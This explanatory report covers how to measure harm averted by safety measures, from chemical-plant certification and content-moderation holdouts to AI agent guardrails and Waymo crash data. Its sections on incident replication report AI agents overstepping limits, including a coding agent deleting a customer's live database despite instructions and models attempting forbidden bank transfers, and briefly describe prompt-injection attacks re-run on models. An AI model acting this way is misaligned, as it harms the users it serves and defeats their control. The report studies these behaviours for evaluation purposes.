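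Members had 32 accidents in the ten years before certification, or 3.2 a year, and 23 in the six years after it began, or 3.8 a year. Non-members averaged 5.9 a year in the first period and 6.0 in the second. After adjusting for inspections, fines and permanent differences between plants, Li and colleagues estimated that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, an effect indistinguishable from zero. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), the published version of the study, uses a smaller sample of 1,136 plants and also finds no significant effect.

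The auditors may still have prevented accidents. The 95% confidence interval around the 2014 estimate runs from about 0.44 fewer accidents per 100 plants to 0.62 more, and members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period. Certification could therefore have halved members' accidents, or raised them by three quarters, without the study detecting it. Accidents were so rare that a single year could change the result. The only year with a significant improvement was 2009, when no member had a serious accident, but no member had one in 2004 either, before certification began.

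Li and colleagues think it more likely that plants already had good reasons to prevent accidents, which left auditors little to add. They cite another study in which certification did reduce members' emissions compared with other chemical plants. That fits the idea that outside checks matter most where companies lack their own reasons to act.

### Safer sites, or sites made safer?

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing safety at work, since replaced by ISO 45001. To be certified, a workplace had to set up a formal system for managing hazards and satisfy an outside auditor. Two 2024 studies tested whether certified workplaces then had fewer accidents, and their results differed.

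Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American government injury data. They found that certification attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching with difference-in-differences, they estimated that certification cut total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or do restricted work by 24%.

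A company choosing a supplier can use the certificate as a sign of safety even if the supplier was already safe before certification, but a government deciding whether to subsidise or require certification needs to know about the 20%. BSI, a certification body that profits when firms seek certificates, says the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces and calls it conclusive proof that such a standard benefits an organisation, which is too strong a claim for one study without random assignment.

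Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, found that safety at 211 listed American manufacturers improved more than expected after certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex or one step depended closely on the next. Sales growth, productivity and profits also improved. A good safety system might produce all these gains, but companies might also seek certification when they are already doing well.

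Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, used Danish registers from 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. The adopters had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it. Someone who looked only at the later years would have attributed the whole 15% difference to certification, although almost all of it existed beforehand. Reportable accidents of all kinds did not fall either.

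### Why the American and Danish results differ

Preparation for certification is the hardest thing to interpret. Danish workplaces may have spent several years improving their safety in order to qualify, as American sites may have done before they joined OSHA's programme. Suppose matched workplaces had 100 severe accidents both two years before certification and three years after, while the adopters had 86 before and 85 after. The standard averted one accident if the adopters had always been at 86, but 15 if they had been at 100 before they started to prepare.

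Dyreborg and colleagues accept that their data fit either account. Records from five or ten years before certification would show whether the 14% gap existed before then, but they would not settle the question. A new manager who cares about safety might improve the workplace and apply for the certificate as part of the same effort. In that case, the improvement would have happened without the standard.

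Preparation does not explain why the American workplaces kept improving after certification, but a difference in the law might. Danish employers must already assess the risks in their workplaces, whereas American federal law does not require employers in general to have a safety management system. If averted harm is measured against the legal minimum, the same certificate would avert less in Denmark, where that minimum is higher. Neither study tested this explanation.

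The studies also counted injuries differently, since the American data start with what employers record and the Danish data come from an insurance register. As with OSHA's programme, certification may have led the American sites to log a larger or smaller share of their injuries, so the true reduction could be smaller or larger than 20%.

Chance is a less likely explanation, but still possible. A further 20% fall from 86 would have brought the Danish adopters to about 69. The confidence interval for the later years runs from 75 to 97, so a fall of that size looks unlikely. But the starting figure is also uncertain and could have been as high as 98.

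### From chemical plants to AI developers

Whether a voluntary programme attracts better or worse performers depends on what it offers. Responsible Care offered better public relations and set no standard for past performance, and it attracted large, visible firms that polluted more than their peers. OHSAS 18001 offered a certificate that firms had to earn, and it attracted safer workplaces. Publishing an AI safety framework looks more like joining Responsible Care. A developer can publish one whatever its incident record, and the companies under the most public scrutiny have the most to gain. Simply comparing developers that have frameworks with those that don't could therefore understate what frameworks achieve. The same comparison for a certificate that only well-run developers could obtain would probably overstate its effect.

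The chemical studies also suggest estimating averted harm separately for each kind of victim. When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the developer may lose the customer, but when a model helps a fraudster write convincing emails, the people harmed are strangers. If voluntary work is more effective at preventing harm to customers, a large reduction in customer complaints would be little evidence of a reduction in fraud. A single count of all incidents would hide this difference.

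Sample size carries over least well to evaluations of a developer's safety work. Li and colleagues had 1,460 plants and 16 years of data, and still could not have detected a halving of accidents. If an evaluator compares two equally large groups of deployments, one with a safety process and one without, and incidents happen independently, an 80% chance of detecting a halving requires about 47 incidents in the group without the process and 24 in the other. Detecting a 20% reduction, the size of the American OHSAS estimate, requires about 350 and 280 incidents. Minor incidents may well be that common, but serious ones are hopefully rarer.

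The number of independent decisions may matter even more than the number of incidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 228 member firms and 1,735 others. Each of the few leading AI developers makes one decision about its safety process that affects all its deployments, so even a thousand deployments by one developer count as a single case.

The older studies also relied on records that the companies did not control. American employers had to report deaths and multiple hospital admissions to OSHA within eight hours. In Canada, evaluators can use injury claims held by provincial insurers. Partnership for Work, Health and Safety's *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (2019) describes research that used matching and difference-in-differences to study certified firms in British Columbia from 2003 to 2016. A similar evaluation in Alberta compared 14,377 certified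 firms with 11,338 others. An evaluator of AI safeguards would often have only the developer's own logs.

Researchers need a record of who did what as well as outside records of harm. Li and colleagues repeatedly asked the American Chemistry Council for its membership data for 2002 to 2004, but it refused, so they had to assume that firms listed as members in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout. For AI, the record would need to be more detailed, with the date on which each developer turned each safeguard on, changed it or turned it off.

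A chemical plant may run much the same process for a decade, so it makes sense to compare it with its own past. That comparison is harder for AI developers, who replace their models every few months. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) deals with a milder version of this problem. Ontario launched a voluntary safety programme shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the evaluators had to estimate its effect on injury rates with and without COVID. They could at least try to separate the programme's effect from the pandemic's, which is harder to do when a developer introduces a stronger safeguard and a more capable model on the same day.

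## Can a developer measure the effect by withholding a safeguard at random?

A developer that launches a new model and a new safeguard on the same day can still separate their effects by giving all users the model but withholding the safeguard from a randomly chosen group. Evaluators call this group a *holdout*.

### How a holdout works

The developer randomly assigns users, business customers or single pieces of content to a holdout or a protected group. It switches the safeguard off for the holdout, treats the two groups identically otherwise, and counts the incidents in each over the same period. The difference between the two incident rates, multiplied by the size of the protected group, estimates the averted harm.

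Suppose a developer has 10 million users and withholds a safeguard from 500,000 of them at random. After a year it finds 50 incidents among those 500,000, or 10 per 100,000 users, and 380 among the other 9.5 million, or 4 per 100,000.

**Averted harm** = (10 − 4) ÷ 100,000 × 9,500,000 = 570 incidents

The prevented fraction is 60%. With the safeguard, the holdout would have had about 20 incidents, so the measurement cost about 30.

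A random draw removes self-selection because it doesn't depend on anything about the user. Each group gets roughly the same proportion of careful users, fraudsters and security engineers, and of kinds of people that nobody thought to record. Y0 then differs between the groups only by chance, and a confidence interval shows how large that difference could be.

Evaluators must compare the groups as they were randomly assigned. If users assigned the safeguard could turn it off and the developer dropped those who did from the comparison, the remaining users would again be a self-selected group.

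### What Meta holds out

In *Integrity holdouts*, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains that it delays enforcement on a small share of the content that breaks its rules so that it can compare cases where it acted with cases where it did not. It never delays action on severe violations such as images of child exploitation. In one undated version, Meta promises to act on the held-out content within 7 days. The version it updated in March 2026 allows up to 28 days.

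This design uses late enforcement as its baseline, which is milder than no enforcement. A 7-day limit leaves out any views a post would have gathered from the eighth day onwards. A 28-day limit captures more of them but leaves the post in front of people for longer. Neither limit accounts for posts that Meta never detects, or for an author who posts more because nobody acted on the first post.

Meta gives no results in either version and does not say how much content it holds out. It does publish *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to content breaking its rules. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) reported that hate speech made up about 5 of every 10,000 views, and he credited much of the drop to Meta's technology. But prevalence measures only Y1, and it would also fall if people posted less hate speech. The holdout results could test Rosen's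 explanation if Meta published them.

### A test without the platform's help

Outside researchers have run a similar experiment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter (now X), to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It then hid toxic posts, comments and replies for six weeks for 391 of them, chosen at random. The cutoff was a toxicity score of 0.3, which roughly means that three in ten human raters would call the text toxic. The adverts didn't mention toxicity, so people probably didn't join to avoid it.

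These users saw content that was, on average, 73% less toxic than what the control group saw. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not filter what they wrote. They spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer adverts there, which gives a platform a financial reason not to copy the experiment. They spent 22% more time on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing.

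The platforms kept moderating for everyone, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured what a stricter filter would add, not the full effect of moderation.

### How many users it takes

Toxic posts are common enough for 742 people to be informative. Serious incidents are much rarer. If the two groups are the same size, the number of users needed in each is roughly:

**Users per group** = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

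Here p₁ is the incident rate without the safeguard and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring an effect where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of detecting a real effect of the stated size. If the safeguard cuts incidents from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 users:

7.84 × 0.000015 ÷ 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million users per group

Groups of that size would have 47 incidents without the safeguard and 24 with it, the numbers needed to detect a halving, so withholding the safeguard would cause about 24 extra incidents.

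| Incidents without the safeguard | Reduction | Users per group | Extra incidents in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 users | 50% | 4.7 million | 24 |
| 1 per 100,000 users | 20% | 35 million | 71 |
| 1 per 10 million users | 50% | 470 million | 24 |

Multiplying the formula by (p₁ − p₂) gives the number of extra incidents, 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂), which depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If incidents are rarer but the ratio is the same, the test needs more users but causes no more extra incidents. Testing a weak safeguard takes more incidents than testing a strong one, because a smaller difference is harder to detect.

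A developer with many users can shrink the holdout by making the protected group larger. If the protected group is 19 times as large as the holdout, 3.2 million people in the holdout are enough for the first row, and the extra incidents fall from 24 to 16. Enlarging the protected group further hardly helps.

The formula also assumes the developer learns of every incident and knows which account caused it. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually can't tell which AI model wrote it, let alone whose account. If the developer could trace only half the incidents in each group, it would need twice as many users, and the holdout would suffer 47 extra incidents instead of 24. Clustered incidents, such as one attacker hitting hundreds of victims, raise these numbers further.

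### Harm that crosses between groups

A holdout gives the wrong answer when one group's treatment affects the other group's outcomes. Suppose 100 fraudsters each open up to 20 accounts and stop after their first success, and a filter blocks every attempt from a protected account. If the developer withholds the filter from a random 5% of accounts, each fraudster has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of getting at least one unprotected account. About 64 frauds take place, all in the holdout. The protected group is 19 times as large, so the developer would calculate that the filter averted 64 × 19 = 1,216 frauds. Without the filter there would have been 100 frauds, so it averted about 36.

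The comparison can also understate the safeguard's effect. Users in the browser experiment wrote less toxic posts when they saw fewer toxic posts. If a platform protected 95% of its users, those users would write less abuse, and people in the holdout would see less of it too. This would narrow the gap between the groups.

Developers can reduce both errors by assigning whole groups together, such as all the employees of a business customer or everyone in one country. But people in the same company or country tend to have similar risks, so a million users in 50 companies provide much less information than a million separate users.

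### When the measure is not the harm

Serious incidents are rare, so experimenters often count something more frequent instead, such as views of harmful posts. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment during the 2020 American election that reduced the number of posts consenting users saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Exposure fell by about 70%, but the researchers found no measurable effect on numerous outcomes they had specified in advance. An evaluator who counted only views might have reported a 70% reduction in harm.

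The result does not prove that misinformation is harmless either. In an article published by the University of Technology Sydney, the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu pointed out that the experiment lasted three months and removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. It also covered only sources that fact-checkers had caught spreading misinformation at least twice. Such a small change may not shift beliefs that people formed over decades, and false claims could also do harm without changing beliefs.

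AI developers face the same problem when they measure a model's behaviour. None appears to have published results from a holdout of real users, and the public evidence comes mostly from tests on set tasks. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested four models as agents, with and without a guardrail that checked each action before the agent carried it out. The guardrail cut the average rate of unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.7%, and to 7.1% when it also corrected the agent's plan. The share of tasks completed stayed between 70% and 71%. For three of the four models, the safety of their text was a poor guide to the safety of their actions, so a developer that tested only text could badly misjudge a safeguard for agents.

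Even the 33% overall reduction is an average over the tasks the testers happened to choose. With the full guardrail, unsafe actions fell by 51% in file and database tasks but by only 23% in system administration. A developer whose customers mostly administer servers should expect the smaller effect.

### When the control group is already protected

In 2020, the same year as Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' study, Guess and colleagues ran a related experiment. From 24 September to 23 December, they showed a random group of Facebook users the posts in their feeds newest first, while a control group kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. Content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithm's feed than of the chronological feed, which suggested that the algorithm protected people from it.

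Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group was not using the ordinary algorithm, because Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% during the period.

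If that estimate applied to the whole experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have reduced the untrustworthy share by 22% relative to the time-ordered feed, instead of 41%. Taking the share under the ordinary algorithm as 100, the emergency measures would have cut it to 76, and the time-ordered feed would have stood at 76 ÷ (1 − 0.409), or about 129. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods do not match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a surge in misinformation after the election might make their estimate too low.

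The control condition may have changed more than once. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. The memo describes 12 of the 63 measures. One reduced the reach of posts in proportion to the probability, estimated by software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Meta withdrew this measure in early December, while the experiment was still running, and restored it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The dates and effects of most of the others are not public.

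Guess and colleagues accepted that the control condition had changed. *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* (Beckwith, 2024) reports their reply that this limits how far the results apply elsewhere but does not make them invalid. They are right about the comparison they made, because the random draw kept the groups alike while the algorithm changed. Bagchi and colleagues are right that most readers wanted to know about Facebook on an ordinary day. They also reasonably worry that a company could change its algorithm to improve its image when it knows researchers are studying it.

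Rizoiu raised the same problem about the experiment on untrustworthy sources, which tested extra cleaning on a feed that the emergency measures had already cleaned. An AI developer that withholds one filter while its account bans and monitoring continue will likewise learn only what that filter adds to them. It should record every change to the other safeguards during the test so that outsiders know what the filter was added to.

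### Cheaper substitutes

A *staggered rollout* gives every user the safeguard eventually, but in random order. With 20 million users in four equal waves a month apart, the first wave has the safeguard for three months before the last wave gets it. The method works better for common harms than for rare ones. At 1 incident per 100,000 users a year, 5 million unprotected users would have about 12 incidents in those three months, which is too few to detect a halving. The order must be random because if the developer starts with its most trusted customers, the later waves will have more incidents even if the safeguard does nothing.

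In *silent running*, a filter examines real requests and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. Reviewers can then follow some of the flagged requests and see how many led to harm, which would let them estimate two of the unknown multipliers between blocked attempts and averted harm. Because no user was refused, reviewers cannot learn how many would have reworded their request or given up. If no other safeguard is in place, silent running puts every user in the holdout group. Staff who see a flagged request leading to an attack also have to step in, which changes the outcome they were trying to measure.

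Researchers can also estimate a safeguard's effect by simulating it on old records. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used *Twitter's hateful conduct policy* to label recorded tweets, then simulated moderation by software and human reviewers together to estimate how much exposure to hate speech the platform could have prevented. A simulation like this puts nobody at extra risk, but old tweets cannot show how real users might have reacted to the removals.

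Comparing a system before and after an update is even easier, but the model and the safeguard often change together, as with OpenAI's two versions of Astra. The measurement can change too. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

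### When a company removes a safeguard

Evaluators can also learn from what happens when a developer removes protections. In January 2025 Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that it would rely more on users' reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) compares that quarter with the last quarter of 2024. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. The prevalence of most kinds of violating content on Facebook hardly changed, but bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

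Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in the same period. If removals can halve while most prevalence figures barely move, many of the earlier removals probably prevented little. But Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules to allow some posts it used to ban. Those posts no longer count as violations, so hate speech prevalence could look stable while people saw more of them.

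The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that abusive comments aimed at members of Congress tripled after the change and violent threats against them quadrupled, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that Meta questioned these conclusions and said its own data showed that hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

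Threats against Congress were rising anyway. *Threats against Congress spiked in 2025, extending a three-year rise* (NBC News, 2026) reports that the Capitol Police counted 9,474 cases in 2024 and 14,938 in 2025, a 58% increase. That is much less than a tripling, but the two counts cover different things, and some of the police cases may have started on Facebook. None of these figures compares people under the new rules with similar people still under the old ones at the same time.

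A comparison group makes this kind of evidence stronger. Facebook reduced the visibility of news for several years, then reversed the policy in 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares 40 news organisations with 21 pages that did not publish news. Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose, so a general decline in Facebook use cannot explain the fall. After the reversal, reactions to news increased, especially for low-quality sources. However, the data end in mid-February 2025, and reactions to bad articles are not a direct measure of harm.

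### Is it right to withhold protection?

The ethical objection to a holdout is that the developer knowingly leaves people exposed to harm it believes it could prevent. Consent only partly answers this objection. The people in the browser experiment agreed to take part and bore the effects themselves, but when an AI model helps a fraudster, the victim is usually someone who has never used the model or agreed to the experiment.

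But safeguards also do damage, and without a test nobody knows how much good they do. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of pieces of content a day. That estimate implies at least 200,000 mistaken removals a day. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found that some filters for language models reject harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The filters it lists also take from about 0.04 seconds to about a second per request.

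Some safeguards may do nothing. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* tested a video meant to protect Twitter users against manipulation. In both the treated and control groups, about 0.47% of the links posted led to unreliable sources. A company that had skipped the test could have kept showing the video and claimed that it stopped viewers from sharing misinformation.

Withholding a safeguard causes extra harm only if the safeguard works. If it doesn't, the developer learns to spend its money elsewhere. The ethical case for a test is therefore strongest when the developer is unsure whether the safeguard works. That case weakens as evidence builds up during the test, so the developer should decide in advance when to stop. A test is also easier to justify when engineers cannot install a safeguard everywhere at once, because some people have to wait anyway and choosing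 the order at random does not delay protection on average.

Users are not always fully protected when a developer forgoes a holdout. In 2025, Meta relaxed enforcement for its users at large, which exposed far more people than a small random trial of the new rules would have. It is still unclear from the public evidence what effect the change had.

The severity of the possible harm matters more than any of this. Delaying the removal of a rude post by a week is a small wrong that a company can defend if it learns something useful. But even one extra incident would be unacceptable if the company withheld a filter that refuses help with biological weapons. Such incidents are also so rare that no holdout could measure the filter's effect.

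## Can an incident be re-run with the safeguard removed?

A developer should not remove a filter against serious harm for real users, but because software is easy to copy, it can remove the filter in a closed copy of the system, where nobody gets hurt. It can then recreate the situation, run the AI system in it many times with the safeguard and many times without, and compare how often harm follows. A single re-run proves little because a language model may act differently each time it meets the same situation.

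### An incident report as a causal claim

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, present a system called ROGUE-AI that re-runs publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. They treat each report as a claim that one feature of the situation, the *hazard*, led an agent to cause harm. For a given model, they define the hazard's effect as:

**Effect of the hazard** = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

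"Pr" means probability. "Do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard, instead of comparing situations that happened to have it with ones that did not. The report is correct for that model if the effect is greater than zero.

Their main example is a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, even though the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the published account, the agent was developing on the same database that the live site used. In the rebuilt version, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search in a demo application. The project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so running them to check the fix wipes 1,206 records. The control version is the same except that the tests use a temporary database.

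Wang and colleagues ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in both versions. The models deleted the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. This supports the published account, but the models differed widely. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, did not delete the records in any of 60 further runs. A developer therefore has to re-run its own model to learn what a safeguard does for it.

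The comparison is valid only under five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | In the Replit case |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some course of action causes the harm when the hazard is present | A scripted reckless agent wipes the records |
| Harm needs the hazard | No course of action causes the harm when the hazard is absent | The same script leaves the live records intact in the control |
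| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Only the tests' database differs |
| Natural path | An ordinary way of doing the task leads to the hazard | Programmers normally run tests to check a fix |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | The rebuild adds no rule, pressure or hint |

The first three conditions make the difference in harm rates an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuilt situation. The last two determine whether the result applies to the original incident. If the rebuilt task urged the agent to hurry but the real customer had not, the estimate could be precise but describe a different situation from the original one.

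### How often the harm came back

Wang and colleagues used 253 reports to build 108 replications of 96 incidents. AI agents did most of the building, and ordinary code scored each run by checking the final state of the files, accounts and messages. Each of the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, though a single harmful run was enough to count. The five models in the main runs reproduced 57 (53%), and only 32 showed a statistically significant difference from the control. Wang and colleagues then returned to the 51 that the main runs had not reproduced. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of them, and another 16 reproduced the harm after the builders gave the agent more turns or added details missing from the first build. So most of the reports describe a mistake that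 some model can make, and current models still make about half of these mistakes at least occasionally.

The replications are also uncertain. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two sets had almost the same overall harm rate but agreed on only 6 of the 11 incidents. Seven of the replications that reproduced harm had no control that differed only in the hazard.

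### Isolating the effect of a safeguard

The same method can measure a safeguard's effect if the experimenter adds or removes it and leaves the hazard in place. One replication involved a tool that changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the system recognised approved tools by name, and in none of 16 when it compared a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at every use.

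Wang and colleagues also tested a warning that told the agent about the hazard, for example that the tests would delete the live database. Any added text might change a model's behaviour, so they compared the warning with a neutral note of the same length that did not mention the hazard. They tested each model on the 7 to 11 replications where it had caused harm most often.

| Text added after each tool output | Runs with harm |
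|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of equal length | 83–98% |
| The hazard, without its consequence | 58–82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

The neutral note made little difference, so the warning worked because of its content. Compared with the neutral note, the full warning prevented at least 97% of the harm for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at least a quarter for each of the other models.

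However, the experimenters already knew the hazard when they wrote the warning. A developer would first have to detect it, so these figures are closer to the most a warning could achieve than to what one would achieve in a deployed system. They also come only from situations where the models nearly always failed, so they do not apply to ordinary use.

### Prevented incidents leave no public report

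ROGUE-AI starts from incidents that happened, so it leaves out those that a safeguard prevented. Suppose two hazards would each cause 100 incidents a year without a safeguard, and the safeguard does nothing against the first but always stops the second. The public record for a year would contain 100 incidents from the first hazard and none from the second. Re-running the recorded incidents with and without the safeguard would show no effect, although it averts 100 incidents a year.

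Wang and colleagues' collection may contain an example. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The low number could mean that defences against prompt injection matter little, or that they stop most attacks. The re-runs give some support to the second explanation. Across twelve published injection attacks on real products, the five current models caused harm in 2 of 180 runs. When the researchers later re-ran eight of these attacks on the older GPT-4.1-mini, five succeeded.

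To estimate averted harm, a developer would have to re-run its near misses with the safeguard removed:

**Averted harm** ≈ number of near misses × (harm rate without the safeguard − harm rate with it)

Suppose a developer recorded 500 near misses in a year. It picks 50 at random and re-runs each one 20 times with the safeguard and 20 times without. If harm follows in 1% of runs with the safeguard and 24% without it, the estimate is 500 × 0.23 = 115 incidents averted. If some near misses would almost always have ended in harm and the others almost never, a sample of 50 leaves a margin of error of about 58 incidents either way. Adding more cases would reduce that margin, but re-running the same 50 more often would hardly change it. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with differences between replications explaining 75% of the variation in harm rates and differences between models only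 2%.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes how such a re-run could work from a complete log. The software repeats every recorded action up to a chosen step and checks that each result matches the original exactly. It then replaces the action at that step and lets the same model continue. For comparison, it also repeats the original action at that step and lets the model continue, because a second attempt might end differently even without the change. This works only if the environment always responds in the same way, so it doesn't work on a live website.

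Re-running an incident more times does not correct errors in the copy of its environment. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses a similar technique to train software agents, warns that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift in the outcomes. For example, if the copy leaves out a bank's fraud check, every re-run will overstate the harm that the safeguard prevented.

Re-runs would still be better than counting every blocked attempt as averted harm. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave agents control of a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. On tasks that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 tried to break the rules in 82% of scenarios when the software blocked violations, but completed a violation in only 41% when the software allowed them. Counting blocked attempts would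 therefore have given an estimate of harm prevented twice as high as a re-run would. Yu and colleagues draw a different lesson, that counting only completed violations hides how often a model tries to break the rules.

The experiment covers two older models and one kind of task, and the block may not have been the only difference between the two conditions. In the researchers' example, the model attempted one transfer of $2,000 with blocking on and two of $1,000 with it off. They had set the models to respond without randomness and say that both conditions gave the models the same information, so the first attempt should have been the same in both.

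Only the developer has the near-miss records this method needs. If the developer also chose which cases to re-run, it could favour those that would have ended badly, so an outside evaluator should draw the sample. Some safeguards leave no near misses. If training has taught a model not to attempt a dangerous action, there is nothing to block or log, so the developer would have to re-run ordinary tasks with a version of the model that lacks the training.

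### Simulated and benchmarked crashes

Developers of automated cars have long used both re-runs and baselines. Waymo (2023), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, listed reconstructions of fatal crashes among its safety evidence. According to an article on techyes, the company simulated dozens of real fatal crashes from Arizona to measure the safety of its vehicles. This method has the opposite problem to ROGUE-AI because it starts from crashes that human drivers had. It can show which of those crashes the software would have avoided, but not which new ones it would have caused.

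Comparing crash rates over all the miles driven counts both. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be a 2025 paper by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes research based on more than 220 million miles as peer-reviewed, but those totals come from the company's later updates.

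Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and claims they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance. It estimates the human rate at 3.77 such crashes per million miles, or about 1,023 in total, compared with 0.67 per million, or about 182, for its own cars. The human rate serves as Y0, so the claimed reduction depends on how Waymo calculated that rate.

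Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%. For crashes with injuries there, the two sources give:

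| San Francisco, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo's cars | Averted | Prevented fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 6.04 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 1.27 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 76% |

The prevented fractions are fairly close, but Waymo's figure for averted crashes is six times that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes across the whole urban area, including Oakland, and leave out minor robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported. Adding unreported crashes would raise their human rate only from 1.27 to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from which streets and crashes each team counted.

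Critics also ask whether Waymo's cars drove on easier roads. Both comparisons exclude freeways, but 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests the cars drove more on slow streets, though nobody outside the company has the mileage by speed limit needed to confirm it. The IIHS study itself relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily.

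Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Comparing Waymo with newer cars tests part of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. A careful human driver would be a harder standard to beat. *Waymo Says It Built A Better Benchmark For Comparing Robotaxis To Humans* reports that Waymo has built a simulation of one with researchers at TU Delft.

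Injury comparisons are harder to interpret because driverless cars are often empty. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that a smaller share of crashes of driverless vehicles from several operators caused injuries than of human drivers' crashes, and that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but that it could shrink or disappear if robotaxis add traffic.

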